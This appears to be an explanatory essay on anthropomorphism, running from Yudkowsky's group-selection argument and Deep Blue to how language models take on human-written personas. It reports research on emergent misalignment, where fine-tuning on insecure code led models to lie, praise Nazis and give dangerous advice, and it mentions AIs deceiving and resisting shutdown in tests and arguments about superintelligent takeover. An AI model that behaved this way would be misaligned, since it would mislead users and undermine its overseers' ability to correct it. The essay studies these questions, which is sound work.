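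His example is a group of biologists who, before 1966, expected predators to limit their own breeding so that they wouldn't run out of prey. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that expects a shortage of food. Someone might suggest that each couple have only one child, but nobody would suggest having as many children as possible and then eating one another's, especially the girls. The brain searches only for solutions that people would like, so the second plan never occurs to them and they don't feel that they have rejected it.

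Natural selection has no such preferences. Genes for breeding freely and eating other animals' young would quickly replace genes for restraint, and Yudkowsky thinks mutation produces both kinds about equally easily.

Yudkowsky argues that people who are told evolution doesn't work like a human mind rarely discard the predictions they made by assuming it does. They look instead for a reason why natural selection would produce the same result. Biologists who expected foxes to restrain themselves appealed to group selection, arguing that populations of restrained foxes would survive famines that wiped out greedy ones. None of them would have cited their own preferences as a reason, but those preferences had suggested the prediction, and the group selection argument made it no less likely to be wrong.

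Yudkowsky traces the habit to politics, where our ancestors did well by persuading the tribe that its interests required what they themselves wanted. Arguments have no effect on evolution, so the skill is useless there. He remarks that the post has "a fairly heavy subtext" about unfriendly AI. Someone who hopes that an AI will be kind can likewise find reasons why any intelligent being would see the value of kindness.

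As an account of these biologists, this is mostly guesswork. Yudkowsky cites no evidence that they began with a picture of harmony in nature and then looked for a mechanism. A commenter on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, his longer 2007 post on the same episode, suggested that they may have started from the fact that elephants and lions have far fewer young than frogs and spiders. Yudkowsky also accepts in that post that a bad origin doesn't make a belief false, so he needs biology to settle whether foxes restrain themselves.

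### When restraint can evolve

Individual selection can favour small families, because an animal that lays four large eggs may leave more surviving young than one that lays eight small ones. The disputed claim was that animals would leave fewer surviving young than they could, for the good of the population.

The trouble is that greedy foxes also eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave behind. A gene for restraint can spread only if enough of the benefit goes to other carriers of the gene. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition as

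C/B < F_ST

C is the number of surviving offspring an animal loses by making the sacrifice, and B is the number gained by the animals that benefit. F_ST measures how the population is divided. Yudkowsky describes it as the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour, where a neighbour is any animal that benefits from the restraint.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fox that holds back loses 2 surviving cubs, and the spared rabbits let its neighbours raise 5 more between them. C/B is then 2/5, or 0.4. If F_ST is 0.1, the condition fails, even though the population as a whole gains 3 cubs. Weighted by relatedness, the neighbours' gain is worth only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 cubs to the gene, against a loss of 2. For restraint to spread with these numbers, the neighbours' relatedness would have to exceed 0.4, which is close to the 0.5 of full siblings. If F_ST stayed at 0.1,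 the benefit would have to exceed 20 cubs.

Yudkowsky also reports a computer simulation in which altruism reduced its carriers' fitness by 3 per cent and all-altruist groups did twice as well as all-selfish ones. Both types persisted when groups had 25 animals and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of those that died. Doubling either the group size or the fitness loss let selfishness take over completely. He concludes that group selection for restraint is mathematically possible but unlikely among foxes. He adds that observation settled the matter, because real predators did not restrain their breeding, though he admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

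### What the beetles did

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade produced group selection in the laboratory using flour beetles. In one treatment he repeatedly founded new groups from the largest existing groups, and in another from the smallest. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second.

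Yudkowsky says that the small groups stayed small because the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". The early group selectionists would have expected them to lay fewer eggs instead. His explanation is plausible, since cannibalism already does much to control the numbers of these beetles. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days an adult female ate about seven eggs, an adult male two and a larva twelve.

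The detail about female larvae is less well supported. Yudkowsky cites only Wade's paper for it, and a commenter on the 2007 post objected that his report of the experiment was "not completely accurate". Flinn and Campbell's figures show that females do more of the eating than males, but this isn't evidence that they prefer to eat females. The detail makes the story more memorable, but the argument requires only that selection for small groups favoured something that a person planning for the tribe would never have proposed.

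Supporters of group selection draw a different lesson from the same beetles. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argued that the experiment proves group selection right because the populations did become small, and how they did so hardly matters. In *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson reports a review which found that selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment that tried it, even where selection within groups pulled the other way. According to University of Utah lecture notes, most biologists doubt that group selection matters much in nature, but it was stronger in Wade's beetles than the models predicted.

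Yudkowsky can accept most of this, since he objects to what people expected group selection to produce. But one of Wilson's examples limits how far we can generalise from the beetles. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, selected caged hens for egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, he got vicious hens that laid well by keeping their neighbours from laying, and production fell. When he instead bred from all the hens in the best cages, he got peaceful hens, and production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

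So group selection sometimes gives the result that a kind human would have picked. The beetle groups were selected for small numbers, which eating eggs helps to achieve, but the hens' cages were selected for total eggs, which attacks on neighbours reduce. A biologist who had learned from the beetles always to expect the ugliest outcome would have been wrong about the hens. Predicting either result requires asking what is being selected for and what the animals can do to achieve it. The same caution applies to using the beetles as a guide to AI.

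### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One of the book's online supplements, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, describes a second error alongside anthropomorphism, which is to assume that an AI must behave like a stereotypical mindless machine. It calls this mechanomorphism.

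Yudkowsky and Soares reject both anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism, even in arguments that support their view that AI is dangerous. Some people expect AIs to take revenge on humanity for making them work without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call this anthropomorphic, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness. Others expect an AI to carry on blindly with its task, like a runaway lawnmower, until it has wiped us out without knowing that we minded. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphic. They think an AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care. They cite *The Matrix* again as an example of both mistakes at once, because its machines are coldly logical but also disgusted by human illogic.

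Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov, who was world chess champion in 1989 when an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever hold the title. He called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought chess took intuition and imagination, and he couldn't see a machine having either.

In February 1996 he played a match against IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game the computer gave up a pawn for a better position, which Kasparov later called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought that a computer couldn't see the long-term consequences of changes in pawn structure. He lost that game but won the match by avoiding positions that gave the machine something definite to calculate, and concluded that he had a few years left. Deep Blue beat him in a rematch in 1997. (The supplement says that he lost the world championship to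 it, but the title was not at stake, and he held it until 2000.)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Deep Blue had no intuitive sense of a position. It searched an enormous number of continuations and scored the results with a fairly simple formula. Its choices reflected the long-term effects of weak pawns because it searched far enough ahead to reach them. In the supplement, they write that it examined two billion positions a second, which seems to be about ten times too many, as the usual figure for the 1997 machine is around 200 million. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since either number is far beyond any human player.

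Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kasparov mistakenly pictured a chess computer as a human player without the inspiration. They therefore regard mechanomorphism as anthropomorphism with an extra step. Both rest on the assumption that a working mind must work like ours, from which people conclude either that a capable machine must be humanlike (anthropomorphism) or that a machine unlike us can't be capable (mechanomorphism). They acknowledge that Kasparov was partly right, since modern chess programs also use neural networks that judge a position at a glance, and play worse without them.

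They recommend looking instead at how an AI is made and how it behaves. Yudkowsky asked similar questions about the tree and the river in 2008, but here the answers have to show what sort of mind the AI is.

### Is the fear itself anthropomorphic?

Several critics have argued that warnings of AI takeover are themselves anthropomorphic. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence in general. He said that being intelligent is different from wanting power. Pinker also rejects group selection, even in its revived form, in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that an AI would have no such drive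 unless somebody built it in.

Yudkowsky said much the same about retaliation in 2001. He and these critics agree that intelligence doesn't automatically bring human drives, and that people who imagine a resentful or power-hungry robot are projecting human psychology onto it. They disagree about whether an AI needs such drives to be dangerous.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, as bridges and chemicals do. But he thinks the special fear of AI comes from taking traits we see in ourselves, such as "intentionality" or "general intelligence", and imagining "super" versions of them. He calls these pseudo-traits because they may refer to something real, but too vaguely for claims about them to have a clear meaning. He argues that a special fear would make sense only if there were something it is like to be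 the machine, as there is something it is like to be a bat, and if the machine's experience were an enhanced version of ours. He is willing to suppose that a computer could meet the first condition, but he denies that the AIs people are now building do.

Rao also objects to extrapolating from games. Looking 30 moves ahead makes a program better at Go, but he doesn't think this gives "superintelligence" a meaning, since a printed bus timetable could be said to look 1,000 moves ahead.

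Yudkowsky and Soares would answer all three with the example of Deep Blue. It had no passion for chess and no desire to prove itself, but it still behaved as though it wanted to win, countering whatever Kasparov tried. That answers Pinker and LeCun on one point, because the machine needed no drive to dominate to beat him. It also counts against Rao's first condition, because whether Deep Blue had any subjective experience made no difference to who won. The bus timetable is a poor comparison because it stays the same whatever the passengers do, while Deep Blue chose each move in response to its opponent's last one.

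Rao's point about games is harder to answer. Deep Blue only played chess, a game with fixed rules, and its programmers had specified its goal. It could not make plans about the people who might switch it off, because nothing in the program represented them. The example shows that a system can pursue an outcome very effectively without feeling anything, but not that an AI would pursue outcomes of its own in the wider world, or that people would be unable to stop it if it did.

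It also doesn't show that the AI would want something bad for us. Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful AI would most likely be indifferent to humanity, and would kill people as a side effect of pursuing strange ends that nobody had chosen for it. They argue in a later chapter of the book that an AI would have such ends. The argument against anthropomorphism can't establish this, because it only removes one reason to expect an AI to share our aims. An AI might still share some of them for another reason, such as the way its developers trained it.

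## Language models trained on human writing

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI would not hit back if someone punched it, but he allowed one exception, for an AI that had read the archives of the internet and might copy the response. The language models behind today's chatbots are much like that exception. They work very differently from brains, and natural selection played no part in making them, but they learned by predicting what people write.

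This makes it harder to say when comparing a chatbot to a person is a mistake. It helps to separate three questions: whether thinking of the chatbot as a person helps predict what it will do, whether its inner workings resemble a person's, and whether it feels anything. The answers can differ. For example, readers can often guess what Sherlock Holmes will do next, although he has no brain and feels nothing.

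### The author and the character

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Predicting text takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Researchers call the network that pre-training produces a base model. In post-training, the developers give this network dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that helpful replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

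Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They think post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the network could already play. During pre-training, the network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and film robots, and the assistant in a dialogue could at first be almost any of them. Each post-training example is evidence about which one it is, making characters who would have given that reply more likely and the rest less likely. Users mostly talk to the resulting character, which the three call the Assistant.

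A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the network gives 99 per cent of the weight to an honest Assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The honest one adds a security hole to a program without being asked 1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one does so half the time. After one training example containing such a hole, the honest character's weight becomes 0.99 (99 × 0.01) and the malicious character's becomes 0.5 (1 × 0.5), so the malicious character now has 34 per cent of the total. After a second example it has 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for the hole, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the weights would have stayed at about 99 to 1. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the claim that post-training only reweights characters is too strong.

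They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with David and Linda. Yudkowsky's objection to anthropomorphism was that a human brain is a bad guide to things with a very different causal structure. The reply here is that a network trained to predict people has learned enough of their patterns for a human brain to be a useful guide again, at least to the character.

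### Training a model on bad code

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked and without warning the user. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

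Both results fit the persona selection model, though explaining a result is less impressive than predicting it in advance. If training on insecure code had done no wider harm, somebody could have said that this fitted too, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Still, the training examples look more like sabotage than carelessness, since every one contains a security hole.

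The second result also needs qualifying. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misbehaviour on the standard test questions. But when they put the same questions in a prompt that mentioned preparing class materials, as the training examples had, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that prompt.

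In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. We would not expect this from a person, because somebody willing to poison fish dishes would be worrying in other settings too. The persona selection model can accommodate the result, because it allows the context to change which character the network plays, but predicting the result takes knowledge of the training data more than knowledge of people.

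*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned the effect of asking for bad behaviour into a training method. The researchers added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misbehaviour almost vanished. The researchers think the line makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the network's behaviour everywhere. The method also works on traits that have little to do with character. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with a line saying that it always speaks Spanish. When tested without the line, it answered in English but often still used capitals. The method's success is therefore consistent with the persona selection model but doesn't specifically support it.

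But they also got broad misbehaviour by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. People with odd tastes in music are mostly harmless, so anyone reasoning from human psychology would probably not have predicted this.

Better evidence comes from looking inside the networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" pattern of activity in GPT-4o. Strengthening the pattern makes the model misbehave more, and weakening it makes the model misbehave less. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers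 up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the possibility that the bad training creates the patterns by extracting the persona structure before a model is trained to misbehave. Together these studies make a good case that networks reuse character types they learned from human writing. They don't show that the inner workings are human-like, since a network can represent a villain without working like a villain's brain.

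### Whose preferences?

If users talk to a character, the network playing it may or may not have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views on this. One is that the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. (Researchers call the creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.) The other is that the network is more like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own.

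They tested this with a coin flip. In one version, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before giving the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers made 50 variants by pairing five tasks that Claude prefers with five that it avoids, and swapping which one went with heads. The model generally favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model wrote that result about 50 per cent of the time.

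A fair coin's odds don't depend on which task Claude prefers, so a network that only predicted text should have stayed near 50 per cent too. The model was completing the user's message, so post-training had clearly changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including other people's lines. All three would produce the same answers about the coin, so we can't tell from this test whether the network has goals of its own.

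Other behaviour is evidence against the masked creature. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" outside the usual dialogue format, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. It didn't write a poem or pursue any other aim.

A case between the two extremes is also possible. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and the network can play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system deceives the user, and studying the characters' psychology would not reveal the deception.

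Language models' mistakes are another difficulty for the persona selection model. Some models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. The author's mistake doesn't show that the author has stopped writing the character. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as the author's error. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message, would count against the theory.

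### Does knowing about kindness help?

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether training on human writing makes an AI more likely to care about what people care about. They answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." An AI learns facts about the word "kindness" because they help it predict text, but that doesn't make it aim at kindness as people mean it. They think today's AIs run on a tangle of machinery that produces strange results, such as chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. Some of the resulting drives might be loosely related to human concepts, but they think caring about the right things in exactly the right way is a very narrow target.

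They compare the odds to those of monkeys at typewriters producing the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is far more likely but still hopelessly improbable. The comparison assumes much of what they need to prove, because monkeys type at random, while developers keep adjusting a network towards the behaviour they want. People disagree about how close those adjustments bring the network to that behaviour.

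In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that an AI could understand honesty without caring about it. But he thinks that having the concept early in training makes it more likely to shape the AI's motivations. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which never got humans to care directly about spreading their genes. Carlsmith points out that it couldn't have, because until recently no human had that concept. Language models, by contrast, acquire the concept of honesty before anyone starts training them to be honest.

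He also thinks the prediction that AIs will have alien motives lacks evidence. AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue for a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. In a December 2025 talk, he argued that if the theory were right, such cases should have begun to appear, since AIs were nearly capable enough to scheme systematically. He had joined Anthropic by then but was speaking only for himself. He complained that pessimists treat every failure of AI training as evidence but ignore its successes.

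Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs have alien motives. He cites an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat, which repeatedly included strange phrases like "disclaim marinade". But he rejects the inference from alien motives to catastrophe. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no human would, such as mistaking an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, and are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI might have odd motives and still follow instructions safely. He nevertheless calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds smarter than ours to refuse power.

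If the persona selection model is right, the dangers of AI may resemble familiar human failings. Marks and colleagues expect an AI that goes wrong to show traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They recommend treating the Assistant well whether or not it is conscious, because a network that models it on people may otherwise make it resentful. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that vengefulness comes with intelligence, but an AI could still learn it by imitating people.

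*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the persona selection model for current AIs but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence. Human writing contains plenty of kind people but no real superintelligences, so a network would have to extrapolate what a vastly cleverer Claude would value. Meanwhile, it would be training on huge numbers of programming and maths problems, which is nothing like how people grow up, so its values could drift far from any that humans would reach by reflection.

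One commenter replied that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another thought that motives learned earlier would mostly persist, and worried more about a character that hides its resentment until it has power. The essay gives a good reason not to assume that today's results will hold for much more powerful systems, but it doesn't show how those systems' values would change. Marks and colleagues also expect that far more post-training could make models less persona-like, though they hadn't noticed this happening in 2025.

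### Measuring the resemblance

Some evidence suggests that post-training makes language models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. For each transcript, a model assigns a probability to every answer the participant gave. The model's score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answers, so lower is better. An answer assigned a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69, and one assigned 20 per cent scores 1.61. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557.

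Post-trained models nearly always did worse than their base models. The table gives the average gap as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Post-trained models compared with their base models | Average loss of human-likeness (d) |
|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Trained to reason step by step | 0.14 |
| Trained to process images | 0.07 |

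These gaps are small but consistent, and they are growing. For the instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, probably because developers train models to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Researchers trained a model called Centaur on such experiments, and it became better at predicting people, even in new experiments.

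These results are compatible with the persona selection model, because Binz and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary participants, and the Assistant is not one. A network that consistently plays a careful expert should be worse at predicting people who fall for trick questions. The results suggest that imagining a typical person is an unreliable way to predict a chatbot's answers. They come from open models, so they don't show how large the gap is in Claude or ChatGPT.

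### How people talk about models

Researchers increasingly describe their systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this in the abstracts of more than 200,000 computer science papers. They hid the word for the system, such as "model", in each sentence and used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to fill the gap. If so, the sentence counted as anthropomorphic, as did any abstract with at least one such sentence.

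The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers about language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. These figures measure wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "knows" something may only be using shorthand. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the wording reflects assumptions that can hold research back, such as the idea that a model has to reason in human language. They don't want to ban human analogies, which have also led to useful methods.

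Users have meant human descriptions of software as more than shorthand since the 1960s, when people credited an early program called ELIZA with understanding and empathy. ELIZA only matched simple patterns in what they typed. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research that links such impressions to misplaced trust in AI and inflated expectations of it. Studies have found many of the same effects in technical experts as in novices.

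What a chatbot writes about its own feelings is poor evidence of whether it has any. A Claude model running a small vending business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It had no body, and the most likely explanation is that it was producing the sort of thing a human shopkeeper would write. Developers can also easily change what a model says about its feelings through training. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes small open models that, after being trained to be more human-like, expressed feelings more freely, even in answer to questions they hadn't been trained on. We can't tell from their answers before or after this training whether they feel anything.
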